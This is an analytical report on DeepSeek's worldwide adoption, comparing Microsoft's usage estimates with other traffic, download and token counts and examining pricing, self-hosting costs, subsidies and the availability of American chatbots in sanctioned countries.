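Microsoft acknowledges in the January report that "no single metric is perfect" but calls this one the strongest available for comparing countries and says it will add others over time. By May, it had repeated the statement almost word for word and still cited the 2025 technical paper for its method.

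The main strength of Microsoft's measure is its coverage. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) quotes the first *AI Diffusion Report* as referring to telemetry from more than a billion Windows devices. Misra and colleagues point out that a well-known AI index from Stanford University ranks only 36 countries, most of them fairly rich, while theirs covers 147 economies. Given the regional estimates, the true number is closer to 111, which is still far more than 36. They also count people, while some other measures count web traffic, so a few heavy users can't push a small country to the top of the ranking.

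The researchers' second argument is that their results agree with other rankings, since their top five countries all appear in the top twenty of several other indexes. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. One of those indexes, for example, measures how ready governments are for AI rather than how many people use it. Agreement about Singapore and Norway is also little evidence that the estimates for Belarus or Ethiopia are accurate.

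For developing countries, Microsoft's researchers compare their estimates with Google searches for "ChatGPT". They say exceptionally high search interest in Sri Lanka, Peru, Nepal, Pakistan and Panama supports their finding of strong demand among people who are online. The figures in their own table are consistent with this for Pakistan, where 33 percent of people online use AI, and to a lesser extent for Panama and Nepal. They are not consistent with it for Sri Lanka, at 12 percent, or Peru, at 16 percent, which are both below the 20 percent average they give for countries with better internet access.

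Microsoft's researchers also found a strong correlation between AI User Share and income per person (0.83, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly). A link between wealth and AI use is plausible, but the method itself partly produces this correlation, because it multiplies every country's figure by a device factor and people in rich countries own more computers.

Their third argument, that the measure responds quickly to events, has better evidence behind it. A yearly survey might have missed the jump in Chinese use after R1 came out, whereas the telemetry showed it within months. Misra and colleagues note that scaling for phones doesn't affect the trends they observe on computers. If the gaps in Microsoft's data for a country stay roughly the same, changes in that country's figure can be informative even when the figure itself is wrong. Comparing Russia in 2025 with Russia in 2026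 is therefore safer than comparing Russia with Cuba.

Misra and colleagues used a more careful version of the method in a separate study, which estimated AI use in 3,143 American counties and gave an uncertainty range for each. Where a county had little data, they also drew on its neighbours, its state and the age of its population, but in most cases the county's own data still affected the estimate. For the global figures, however, the team assigned the regional value to any country with too little data.

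To test the model, the researchers removed one state at a time and predicted its counties' figures from patterns in the rest of the country. In large counties, the predictions differed from the full estimates by an average of 2 percentage points. The test shows that the model is consistent, but it can't confirm the overall level, because the team scaled the county figures to match its existing national estimate. Misra and colleagues also warn that Microsoft's users may differ from the general population and that their adjustments can't fully remove the resulting bias. That warning is about the United States, where they had rich data and outside surveys for comparison. The global paper gives no uncertainty ranges for any country, including those where Microsoft has the least data.

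## Do other counts show the same pattern?

Other counts only partly resolve Bright Simons's objection that nobody could rigorously show whether DeepSeek was pulling ahead in Africa. They support Microsoft's finding that Chinese chatbots do best in poorer and politically isolated countries, but they put DeepSeek's worldwide share much lower than Microsoft does. Figures for individual African countries are scarce. The counts also suggest that DeepSeek's website traffic peaked in February 2025, almost a year before Microsoft published its report.

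To meet Simons's standard, researchers would have to ask a random sample of people in each country which AI tools they use, then repeat the survey to see whether the answers change. No known survey of African users or developers does this and gives a figure for DeepSeek. The available data come from companies that monitor websites, apps or networks and keep much of their method private. These companies can also miss part of the market. Simons told Criddle that Africans were using small models made on the continent, such as South Africa's InkubaLM, which isn't listed in either of the two large traffic studies below.

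### Visits to chatbot websites

The closest check on Microsoft's map is *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND. It counts visits to the websites of seven American and thirteen Chinese AI services in 135 countries, using estimates from the analytics company Similarweb. The estimates include visits from phone browsers but not the use of phone apps, APIs or downloaded models.

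Chinese services' share of visits worldwide rose from 3 percent in December 2024 to 13 percent in February 2025, mostly because of DeepSeek. By August it had fallen to about 6 percent. That figure covers all thirteen Chinese services, so DeepSeek's own share was lower.

The geographic pattern looks much like the one Microsoft found. Chinese services gained share in all 135 countries, with the largest gains in Russia and in parts of the Middle East, Africa and South America. Gains were small in most of Europe, Australia, and East and South Asia. Between January and August 2025, Chinese services had more than 10 percent of visits in 30 countries and more than 20 percent in 11.

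Wang and Siler-Evans also tested whether poorer countries took up Chinese services more. Before R1, there was no relationship between income per person and the Chinese share. Afterwards the correlation was −0.25, and it remained negative when they controlled for political freedom and for each country's Chinese share in 2024. The pattern is unlikely to be chance, but it is weak, since income accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation between countries.

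Estimates for Yemen differ widely. RAND, using Similarweb's estimates, puts Chinese services at 35.3 percent of visits there in 2025, up from 5.1 percent the year before. *China's DeepSeek*, a newsletter article that reads Microsoft's map country by country, puts DeepSeek at 16 to 20 percent. RAND's figure is higher partly because it includes other Chinese services and the February 2025 peak. Microsoft may also be counting users instead of visits.

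The same article places Ethiopia and Zimbabwe in the 16 to 20 percent band, which supports the Financial Times figures over the lower ones from the Associated Press. But it also puts Afghanistan and Myanmar at 21 to 25 percent. That would place both in the Financial Times list of the top ten countries, but neither is there, so somebody probably misread a colour.

Wang and Siler-Evans cite data from the tracking company Sensor Tower showing that, as of June 2025, people had installed DeepSeek's phone app about a tenth as often as ChatGPT's and Gemini's combined. Installation counts are weak evidence of continued use, because they include people who tried DeepSeek once in January and then deleted it.

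### Was DeepSeek really more popular in poorer countries?

World Bank economists have a second set of traffic estimates. Liu and Wang published the original version of their study in 2024, before R1 came out. It was the first to use website traffic to compare generative AI use across countries. The later edition, *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025), covers 60 AI tools and uses data from the analytics company Semrush.

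DeepSeek's website came second in April 2025, with 296 million visits compared with ChatGPT's 4.46 billion. Visits to the 60 tools in Liu and colleagues' table add up to about 5.78 billion, which makes DeepSeek's share 5.1 percent. They put the share at 6.6 percent, but this looks like a mistake, because 6.6 percent is DeepSeek's traffic as a percentage of ChatGPT's.

They also split both chatbots' traffic by the income of the visitors' countries. High-income countries supplied 44 percent of DeepSeek's visits, upper-middle-income countries 40 percent (half of it from China) and lower-middle-income countries 16 percent. Dividing DeepSeek's visits by ChatGPT's in each group gives a rough measure of DeepSeek's relative popularity:

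| Income group | ChatGPT visits, April 2025 | DeepSeek visits, April 2025 | DeepSeek visits per 100 to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,545 million | 130 million | 5.1 |
| Upper-middle, leaving out DeepSeek's visits from China | 1,000 million | 59 million | 5.9 |
| Lower-middle | 816 million | 47 million | 5.8 |

Outside China, DeepSeek was only slightly more popular in middle-income countries than in high-income ones. The World Bank has classed Russia as a high-income country since 2024, which may narrow the difference a little.

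The RAND study seems to contradict this because Wang and Siler-Evans gave each country equal weight in their correlation, so Yemen mattered as much as India. The totals in the table depend mainly on countries with a lot of traffic, such as India, Brazil and Indonesia, and none of these is among DeepSeek's ten strongest markets in Microsoft's data. DeepSeek can therefore do well in many small, poor countries and still have an ordinary share of the developing world's total traffic.

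Low-income countries are missing from the table because their share of DeepSeek's traffic is too small to show after rounding, but DeepSeek could still be significant in those countries. ChatGPT had only about 10 million visits from all low-income countries that month, so if half a percent of DeepSeek's traffic came from them, DeepSeek would have had about 15 visits for every 100 to ChatGPT. That would fit Microsoft's figures for Africa, but the Semrush data can't confirm it.

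The low-income figures also raise a larger problem with Microsoft's estimates. Liu and colleagues found that 24 percent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT in April 2025. Microsoft's AI User Share for the Global North in the first half of that year was close, at 22.9 percent, though it measures working-age people rather than internet users. In low-income countries, Semrush's figure for ChatGPT was 0.7 percent of internet users, while Microsoft's data implied that 66 percent of connected Ugandans used AI. Semrush probably misses many people who use apps, and ChatGPT is only one product, but neither is likely to explain a hundredfold difference. At least one of the two companies must have very poor data on the poorest countries.

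Microsoft and Semrush also disagree about China. By Microsoft's figures, DeepSeek's Chinese users make up about 16 percent of the world's AI users. Semrush attributes only a fifth of DeepSeek's visits to China, but Liu and colleagues warn that its coverage there is limited, so Microsoft is probably closer. Outside China, DeepSeek has about 4 percent of traffic in Semrush's data. This is consistent with Microsoft's claim that African use was two to four times higher than elsewhere, which implies a range of 3 to 9 percent.

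The sources agree about Russia, but they may all be making the same error. Semrush locates visitors by their internet address, so it places VPN users in the wrong country, and Similarweb may do the same. If Microsoft's method has the same flaw, all the sources exaggerate DeepSeek's share in Russia.

### Clicks and network lookups

StatCounter, whose data Microsoft uses to adjust for phones, also publishes what it calls chatbot market shares. DeepSeek's share was only 0.02 percent worldwide in March 2026, compared with 78.16 percent for ChatGPT and 8.65 percent for Gemini (StatCounter, 2026). In Africa, DeepSeek had 0.01 percent and ChatGPT 79.2 percent in February 2026, according to StatCounter figures reported by Voronoi, a site that publishes charts.

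StatCounter's numbers are a poor guide to how many people use DeepSeek, so they are weak evidence against Microsoft's account of Africa. StatCounter counts referrals, which occur when someone clicks a link in a chatbot's answer to visit another website. A student who asks DeepSeek to solve an equation and then closes the page isn't counted. Similarweb put DeepSeek at 3.2 percent of AI web traffic in February 2026, about 160 times its referral share the following month. A gap that large suggests that DeepSeek's users rarely click through to other sites or that StatCounter fails to recognise most of them when they do.

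StatCounter's referral counts may be somewhat more useful for ranking chatbots within a country. TechRadar's *ChatGPT threatens to kick Google out of the AI search game* reported that ChatGPT led these referrals throughout the G20 group of large economies except in China, where DeepSeek dominated. That would put ChatGPT ahead in Russia, a G20 member, but the measure favours chatbots that show many links, so DeepSeek could have more Russian users than its referrals suggest.

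The network company Cloudflare runs a free service that many people's phones and computers use to look up an internet service's numerical address before opening its website or app. Cloudflare's *ChatGPT's rivals, Kwai's quiet rise* (2025) ranks internet services by these lookups. The method can pick up apps as well as websites, but it gives only ranks and covers only people who use Cloudflare's lookup service. Devices also make lookups in the background when nobody is using a chatbot.

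DeepSeek finished 2025 in tenth place worldwide among generative AI services. It had jumped from outside the top twenty to third place between 28 January and 3 February, then stayed between sixth and tenth for the rest of the year. It ranked higher at weekends, which suggests that people used it more at home than at work.

ChatGPT ranked first in every country on Cloudflare's lists except Venezuela, where Gemini did. In Ethiopia, ChatGPT was among the 30 most popular internet services overall, and Gemini ranked 94th, its highest overall rank in any country. These rankings are evidence against Bloomberg's headline that DeepSeek was beating OpenAI and Google in Africa. They are also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's figure of 56 percent for DeepSeek in Belarus, unless Belarus is not among the hundred or so countries that Cloudflare ranks or the Belarusians who use Cloudflare's lookup service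 are unusual. People who choose their own lookup service may well know more than others about getting around blocks.

DeepSeek may not be the leading Chinese chatbot in some African countries. Cloudflare ranked ByteDance's Doubao second in Angola and Congo. ByteDance offers the chatbot abroad as Dola, formerly Cici. Cloudflare thinks Dola may share some of Doubao's servers, so the ranking probably reflects people using Dola. Microsoft's published list of services leaves out ByteDance's chatbots. If its market shares do too, they can't show this competition.

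### Six countries compared

The table sets Microsoft's estimates beside the other evidence for four African countries, Russia and Belarus.

| Country | DeepSeek's market share (Microsoft) | Other counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 11–18% | Cloudflare: ChatGPT among the top 30 internet services; no figure found for DeepSeek |
| Zimbabwe | 11–17% | No figure found |
| Nigeria | No figure found; at most 17% if Microsoft had enough data | No figure found |
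| Kenya | No figure found; at most 17% if Microsoft had enough data | No figure found |
| Russia | 43% | Wang and Siler-Evans: Chinese services gained more than 10 points; TechRadar: ChatGPT first by referrals |
| Belarus | 56% | No figure found |

Nigeria and Kenya do not appear in the Financial Times chart, where the tenth country had no more than 17 percent, so that is the upper limit for both. Independent evidence supports a large Chinese gain in Russia, though not the exact figure of 43 percent. Simons's objection still applies to the African countries. Microsoft's estimates may be right, but no second source confirms any of them.

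### Downloads and developers

Download counts for open weights are a better measure of what developers are trying than of how many people use a chatbot. A telephone company can serve thousands of customers from a single download, while a hobbyist may download a model and delete it the same evening.

Criddle reported that China had overtaken the United States in the global market for open models, and *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief from Stanford HAI, calls Chinese open-weight models "unavoidable". No download figures for DeepSeek in individual African countries have turned up. Wang and Siler-Evans cite data from Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, in which Meta's Llama 3 was about level with DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen. The article they cite is dated May 2024, eight months before R1 came out, so either the date or the description of the data is wrong.

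There are better figures for tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to many companies' models, publishes the number of tokens each model processes. By August 2025 Chinese models handled about 16 percent of OpenRouter's tokens, according to Wang and Siler-Evans. By April 2026 the share was above 45 percent, according to *Chinese AI Models Q2 2026* (2026), a report by the marketing agency Digital Applied. OpenRouter's developers are not typical of the industry, because many companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Token counts also don't measure how many people use a model, since one busy coding program can use more tokens than thousands of people chatting.

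Much of this growth came from DeepSeek's Chinese rivals. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* describes a market for open models that DeepSeek dominated in December 2024 but shared with Alibaba and others by late 2025. Most of the use was probably outside China, since under 5 percent of requests were in Chinese. In April 2026 the phone maker Xiaomi had 21.1 percent of OpenRouter's tokens. DeepSeek was almost certainly behind Xiaomi, since it shared about another 24 percent with at least four other Chinese companies.

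### Did DeepSeek keep its users?

Visits to DeepSeek's website fell soon after its first success, from 520 million in February 2025 to 315 million in July, according to Citizen Digital's *ChatGPT dominates global AI chatbot market as traffic surges past 46B visits*, a Kenyan report on a study by the marketing firm OneLittleWeb. Most of the fall came by April, when Semrush put visits at 296 million, so traffic was roughly flat from then until July.

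DeepSeek's share kept shrinking because other chatbots grew. By February 2026, Grok, at 3.4 percent of AI web traffic, and Claude, at 3.3, had narrowly overtaken DeepSeek, at 3.2, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping*, which used Similarweb data. Gemini gained the most, rising from 5.7 to 24.4 percent in a year. That gain was larger than ChatGPT's 14-point loss, so the remaining chatbots, including DeepSeek, lost share as a group.

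DeepSeek's smaller share did not necessarily mean far fewer visits. Wang and Siler-Evans counted nearly 8.2 billion monthly visits to the main services in August 2025. If the total was at least as high in February 2026, DeepSeek's 3.2 percent would be at least about 260 million visits, not far below its July 2025 level. These figures are worldwide, so they can't show whether DeepSeek's use rose in Ethiopia while it fell in Germany.

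There is less evidence for the rest of 2026. In June, Sensor Tower put ChatGPT's share of the AI assistant market below half for the first time, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, whose report gave no figure for DeepSeek. Microsoft's May update has no DeepSeek shares in its main text. *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a summary of the September update by the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives none either. The January shares are therefore the latest known from Microsoft.

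Demand may have recovered late in the year. DeepSeek began limiting free use in November because it lacked computing power, and the headline of Ji's article about the limits ranked DeepSeek first in the world by call volume. "Calls" usually means requests from other companies' programs, so the ranking probably reflects developers more than people using the chatbot. The shortage could also have come from too few chips or from growth inside China.

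None of these counts shows Qwen overtaking DeepSeek as a chatbot outside China. Semrush estimated that Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, which runs on Qwen, had 2.7 million visits in April 2025, about a hundredth of DeepSeek's, though that comparison is now old. Competition among Chinese companies has become stronger. When Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, demand was so high that the company stopped selling new subscriptions, according to *China's AI Race*, a post by the supply-chain analysis company Interos.

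## How much did low cost and open release matter?

For ordinary users, DeepSeek's price probably mattered most in early 2025, when its chatbot offered a reasoning model for free while OpenAI charged for its own. American companies matched that offer within weeks. Developers saved more and for longer, but the market shares in Microsoft's report can't show how much those savings helped DeepSeek spread.

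Microsoft's researchers gave both low cost and openness as reasons for DeepSeek's rise. They argued that the free chatbot spared ordinary users the credit cards and paid upgrades they associated with Western models, while the MIT licence opened the model to developers. The two reasons apply to largely different groups, since few chatbot users read software licences.

### Were the rivals free too?

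DeepSeek's main competitors also had free versions. OpenAI has offered one since it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google and Microsoft gave away Gemini and Copilot. None of them asked free users for a credit card. In April 2024 Meta extended its free assistant, which people can use inside WhatsApp, to more than a dozen countries, including Malawi, Uganda and Zimbabwe, where the press later reported that DeepSeek was doing well.

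Microsoft's point about credit cards therefore applies only to paid upgrades. Its researchers cited only one source for it, an article on the marketing site Exploding Topics that compares DeepSeek and ChatGPT.

The main difference between DeepSeek and OpenAI in January 2025 was what they offered for free. OpenAI limited o1 to subscribers, who paid at least $20 a month, while DeepSeek put R1, which did almost as well in tests, into a free app. For a student in Addis Ababa with no bank card, R1 was probably the first strong reasoning model they could use.

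That advantage didn't last long. Microsoft made o1 free in Copilot before the end of January, and OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users a smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January. Google followed in February. Visits to DeepSeek's website fell by more than 40% between February and April. Competition from these free models may have caused some of that drop, but fading curiosity could have too.

DeepSeek kept a smaller advantage in its usage limits. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, free users could send it ten messages every five hours before ChatGPT moved them to a weaker model. DeepSeek had no comparable limit until November 2026. The difference would matter much more to someone working through a long set of exercises than to someone who asks two questions a day.

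American companies also began to offer cheap or free subscriptions in poorer countries. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Go in India in August 2025 for 399 rupees a month, less than $5, and in November began offering users there a free year. Google gave students in several African countries a free year of its paid plan, and gave customers of the Indian phone company Jio 18 months free.

By late 2026 heavy users had less reason to choose DeepSeek, which had begun to ration its free chatbot. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* says that in July people on the company's free and Go plans could use its mid-range model, GPT-5.6 Terra, in its tools for office work and programming.

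### Does a free chatbot explain the map?

DeepSeek's chatbot costs the same in Belarus as in Brazil, so price alone can't explain why its market share differs so much between countries. For price to explain the difference, people in some countries would have to care more about it or have fewer free alternatives.

If cost were the main reason for DeepSeek's spread, its popularity relative to ChatGPT should have been much higher in poorer countries than in richer ones. The World Bank economists found only a slight difference in April 2025. OpenAI and Google had not yet launched their special offers in India and Africa, so those offers can't explain why the difference was so small. The RAND study also found only a weak link with income.

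DeepSeek's chatbot probably had to be free to grow in countries such as Ethiopia and Cuba, where it would surely have had few users at $20 a month. But several of its competitors were free as well.

### What does a small firm pay?

Developers pay different prices. A company that builds a chatbot into its product pays for each token the model reads (input) or writes (output). Providers charge more for output than for input, and less for cached input, which is text they have recently processed and stored.

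Suppose a small firm uses a model to answer 20,000 customer messages a month. Each message requires 4,000 tokens of input, including instructions and earlier messages, and produces 1,000 tokens of output. The firm processes 100 million tokens in total, 80 million of them input. If it uses no cached input, its monthly bill in autumn 2026 would be:

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Monthly bill |
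|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | $0.10 | $0.40 | $16 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $18 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.60 | $24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, peak | $0.30 | $1.20 | $48 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 | $3.75 | $135 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $360 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | $1,440 |

The DeepSeek prices come from Franzen's article on the September launch, and the OpenAI prices come from OpenAI's own lists. The Gemini prices come from *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026), a page by the software vendor Morph, which says it checked them against Google's list on 25 October.

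DeepSeek is no longer the cheapest choice for this firm, but the cheapest models aren't equally good. Huxiu's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Sol和Luna，API价格降至低价区间挑战DeepSeek* (2026) judged V4.1-Flash clearly more capable overall than GPT-6 Luna. If the firm needs that extra ability, it may be fairer to compare DeepSeek with one of the more expensive models, which cost many times as much. If Luna can answer the messages well enough, choosing it saves the firm $6 a month, which is unlikely to affect the decision.

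The time of day matters more than the choice between those two. In early September, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* page listed peak hours as 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC on weekdays, which roughly match the working day in China. The second period runs from 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. in Nairobi, so a Kenyan firm that answers customers in real time would pay the peak rate all morning. A firm in São Paulo would pay the off-peak rate throughout office hours.

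DeepSeek compares better on price when a program reads the same text repeatedly. It charges $0.003 per million tokens for this cached input off-peak, while OpenAI charges $0.01 for Luna. A coding assistant that also used 100 million tokens a month, made up of 95 million cached input, 3 million new input and 2 million output, would cost about $1.94 with DeepSeek off-peak and $2.25 with Luna. At peak times DeepSeek would again cost more than Luna, at $3.87.

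A developer with very little traffic may pay nothing. In March 2026, Google offered Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on its free tier, but used developers' data from that tier to improve its products. A clinic handling patients' questions might reasonably refuse that condition.

### How DeepSeek lost its lead on price

When R1 came out, DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1. At those prices, the firm in the example would have paid about $88 a month for R1 and $2,400 for o1. That difference could determine whether a small company in Accra or Dhaka built a product at all.

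Most of the change at the cheap end of the market came in the summer of 2026. The table shows the same firm's bill for the cheapest model in each company's main range, using DeepSeek's off-peak rate from the time it introduced one.

| Date | DeepSeek's Flash model | OpenAI's Luna model |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-July 2026 | $17 | about $200 |
| Late August 2026 | $31 | $40 |
| Late September 2026 | $24 | $18 |

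OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80 percent at the end of July. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had increased the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna at half the reduced input price and less than half the output price. Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs* (2026) reported that OpenAI attributed the lower prices to more efficient ways of running models and storing repeated text.

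In August, DeepSeek instead raised the peak price of V4-Flash output from $0.28 to $1.32 per million tokens (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). The company said it wanted to allocate its resources more reasonably. It cut prices in September, but they stayed above their July level.

Because of these changes, a remark that Bright Simons of IMANI made to Criddle in January 2026 is only partly convincing. He said that "Africans can't afford very expensive solutions apart from open source", which left them with Meta's Llama or Chinese models. His remark fairly describes the market for the most capable models, where the example firm would still pay OpenAI $1,440 a month. It is less convincing for simple tasks, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheap closed model, was already on sale in 2025. Simons was also talking about open models in general, so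 his remark applies to Llama as much as to DeepSeek.

### What it takes to run the weights

The MIT licence makes the weights free, but a firm needs expensive machines to run them. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters (DeepSeek, 2026). Only 8 billion are active for each input token and 16 billion for each output token, which saves computation. But different tokens use different parameters, so the operator normally has to keep all 552 billion in fast memory.

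The weights need 552 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, or 276 if compressed to half a byte each. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip for data centres, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the operator needs at least seven chips for the full version and four for the compressed one. In practice that means a server with eight, which also leaves memory for users' conversations. DeepSeek invites customers planning to use 2,000 chips to get in touch, but that number is for very large services.

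If such a server costs $300,000 and lasts four years, the hardware alone costs $6,250 a month, about 260 times what the example firm would pay DeepSeek off-peak. The firm would have to process around 26 billion tokens a month, instead of 100 million, for owning the server to be as cheap as paying DeepSeek.

Electricity would also cost more than the firm's entire API bill. An eight-chip server can draw about 10 kilowatts at full load. This one would be idle most of the time, because 20 million tokens of output a month is only about eight a second. If it drew 3 kilowatts on average and power cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the firm would pay about $220 a month. Where the grid is unreliable, the firm would need a generator or batteries. It would also need someone to install the software, spread the model across several chips and fix it when it failed.

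A small model avoids most of this. One distilled version of R1 has 7 billion parameters and takes up about 4 gigabytes when each parameter is compressed to half a byte, so it can run on an ordinary laptop, even without an internet connection. It may be good enough for sorting messages or drafting simple replies.

The clearest examples of companies in developing countries running the large models come from India. In early 2025 the data centre company Yotta launched myShakti, a chatbot built on DeepSeek's open weights and run on Yotta's own machines in India. Krutrim, an AI company started by the founder of the taxi service Ola, offered other developers DeepSeek's models on its Indian cloud service. Both companies already had the computing equipment, which most firms in Ethiopia or Malawi lack.

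Smaller firms can still benefit from the licence without buying a server, because it lets any company with enough equipment host the model and sell access. Customers can then compare prices, or choose a host that keeps data in their own country and accepts local currency. On 18 October 2026, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on the price-tracking site ModelIndex, listed 11 providers of DeepSeek's newest model, released the day before. One of them, InferenceNet, charged $0.08 for input and $0.50 for output, which would cut the example firm's bill to $16.40.

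### Why market share can't measure open release

Microsoft's figures for DeepSeek would not include this use, because they reflect only visits to DeepSeek's own chatbot. DeepSeek's market share in Ethiopia, for example, would not include the use of any services that Ethiopian companies had built on the weights.

Open release may have helped the chatbot indirectly. It brought R1 a lot of attention and let outside researchers examine the model. But Alibaba also released capable open-weight models and ran a free chatbot, which drew far fewer visits than DeepSeek's in April 2025. Semrush's count may leave out Alibaba's separate international site, so the real gap was probably smaller. Even so, a free chatbot and open weights were not enough to make a company popular.

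A survey could separate the two routes by asking companies which models they run and where, then counting their customers. Microsoft's researchers had no such data, so their claim that open release drove DeepSeek's adoption is plausible but untested.

### Do Chinese subsidies pay for the low prices?

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave another explanation for DeepSeek's low prices. He told Criddle that Chinese AI companies receive government subsidies that let them undercut American companies, but he named no programme or amount. He was also arguing for development banks to help pay for data centres and electricity in Africa, where Microsoft sells its services.

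The claim has some support. Chinese local governments subsidise AI, for example by lowering electricity bills for large data centres that use Chinese chips. State-owned China Mobile and China Telecom invested in DeepSeek in 2026. But those investments can't explain low prices in 2025, and general support for the industry doesn't show how much DeepSeek received.

DeepSeek's known funding was mostly private. Liang's investment fund supported the company until its first funding round in 2026, when Tencent invested about 10 billion yuan, the most of any outside investor, according to Yicai's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续* (2026).

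Cheaper engineering is the main alternative explanation. In March 2025, DeepSeek published an estimate that running its models for one day, including the free website and app, cost $87,072 at a rent of $2 an hour for each chip. DeepSeek would have taken in $562,027 that day if every token had earned the full R1 price, but actual revenue was much lower because many users paid nothing and others used a cheaper model. The daily cost comes to about $32 million a year, which a successful investment fund could afford without help from the state. The estimate is DeepSeek's own and leaves out the cost of training and research.

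DeepSeek gave a similar explanation for its lower prices in September 2026. V4.1-Flash uses few parameters at a time. It also needs a quarter as much fast memory as the previous generation to store text it has already processed, and an eighth as much disk space. DeepSeek said it was passing the savings on to customers.

Outsiders can partly check whether DeepSeek's price depends on a subsidy, because anyone may run the same weights. Merge's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* page, in a catalogue for developers, lists several American hosts. The example firm would pay DeepInfra $28 a month before a temporary discount, Fireworks AI $31 and Baseten $48, compared with DeepSeek's $24 off-peak and $48 at peak times. If companies with no obvious claim on Chinese subsidies can sell the model for about the same amount, DeepSeek probably doesn't need a subsidy to run it at that price.

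This evidence is limited because the hosts didn't pay to train the model, so a training subsidy could still have lowered the price everywhere. Some hosts may also be selling at a loss to win customers. The hosts' prices are also for a model released in September 2026, not the ones behind the market shares Smith discussed.

DeepSeek's recent behaviour also suggests that the state isn't generously subsidising its low prices. The company raised its peak output price more than fourfold in August and limited its free chatbot in November. It would have had little reason to do either if it could count on the government to cover its losses. Subsidies may have helped DeepSeek in ways outsiders can't see, but the public evidence for cheaper engineering is considerably stronger.

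## How much was due to missing rivals and to Chinese distribution?

A lack of American rivals probably explains most of the difference between DeepSeek's large market shares in Belarus, Cuba and Russia and its much smaller ones in Africa. The case that Chinese distribution raised DeepSeek's shares is weaker. Huawei promoted DeepSeek's models to African businesses, and two phone brands that sell well in Africa said they would build R1 into their assistants. But Microsoft's figures would not count most of the use that resulted from either effort.

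### Which American chatbots could people use?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish lists of the countries where they offer their services. OpenAI tells developers that its API is unsupported in any country not on its list, but doesn't publish a separate list of excluded countries. The table shows which chatbots people in eight countries could officially use in late 2025, as far as the lists and other evidence indicate.

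| Country | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Copilot | Known changes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | No | No | No | No | None |
| Russia | No | Probably not | No | Unclear | None |
| Belarus | No | Probably not | No | Unclear | None |
| Cuba | No | Probably not | No | Probably not | None |
| Iran | No | Probably not | No | Probably not | None |
| Syria | No | Probably not | No | Unclear | Some Google services returned from January |
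| Ethiopia | Yes | Yes | No | Probably | Claude opened by May |
| Zimbabwe | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably | None |

Some entries are inferences because the lists date from 2026. In June 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* included Ethiopia and Zimbabwe but none of the other six. Cloudflare's rankings confirm that Ethiopians were already using ChatGPT and Gemini in 2025. Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* included Zimbabwe in April 2026 but not Ethiopia. On 1 May, Addis Insight's *Claude AI Expands Access to Ethiopia* (2026) reported that Claude had become available there and that developers no longer needed a VPN to use it.

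The entries for Gemini and Copilot are less certain. Google's country list, which covers its developer services and not the chatbot, includes Ethiopia and Zimbabwe but leaves out the other six. Microsoft offers Copilot in more than 170 markets, but not in mainland China or in "embargoed markets", which it doesn't name. Cuba and Iran almost certainly count as embargoed, but Russia, Belarus and Syria may not.

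### Why were they missing?

American companies choose to exclude some countries, and only partly for legal reasons. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) cites legal, regulatory and security risks, and says Chinese companies get around its ban through subsidiaries abroad. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that the company may suspend accounts used in such places, and that it blocks anyone who pays with a card or account from one. Determined users can often get in with a VPN, but the rules probably put off casual users.

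US sanctions on Iran and Cuba are very broad, but both have exceptions for internet services. In September 2022, two days after Iran's government cut off internet access for most of its 80 million citizens, the U.S. Treasury (2022) issued a licence that let American companies offer Iranians a wider range of services, including some cloud-based ones. OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions, added the licence's terms to the Iran regulations in May 2024, according to *OFAC FAQ 1110*.

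OFAC also changed the Cuban rules that month, clarifying that American companies may export cloud-based services to Cuba to support communication over the internet (Federal Register, 2024). According to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, *OFAC Amends the Cuban Assets Control Regulations*, APIs for social media and video calls may qualify.

It's less clear that a chatbot would qualify for the sanctions exceptions, because they are for communication, and a student who asks ChatGPT to solve an equation isn't communicating with another person. A company has little reason to test this, because free users in Havana or Tehran would bring in almost no money and a mistake could lead to a fine.

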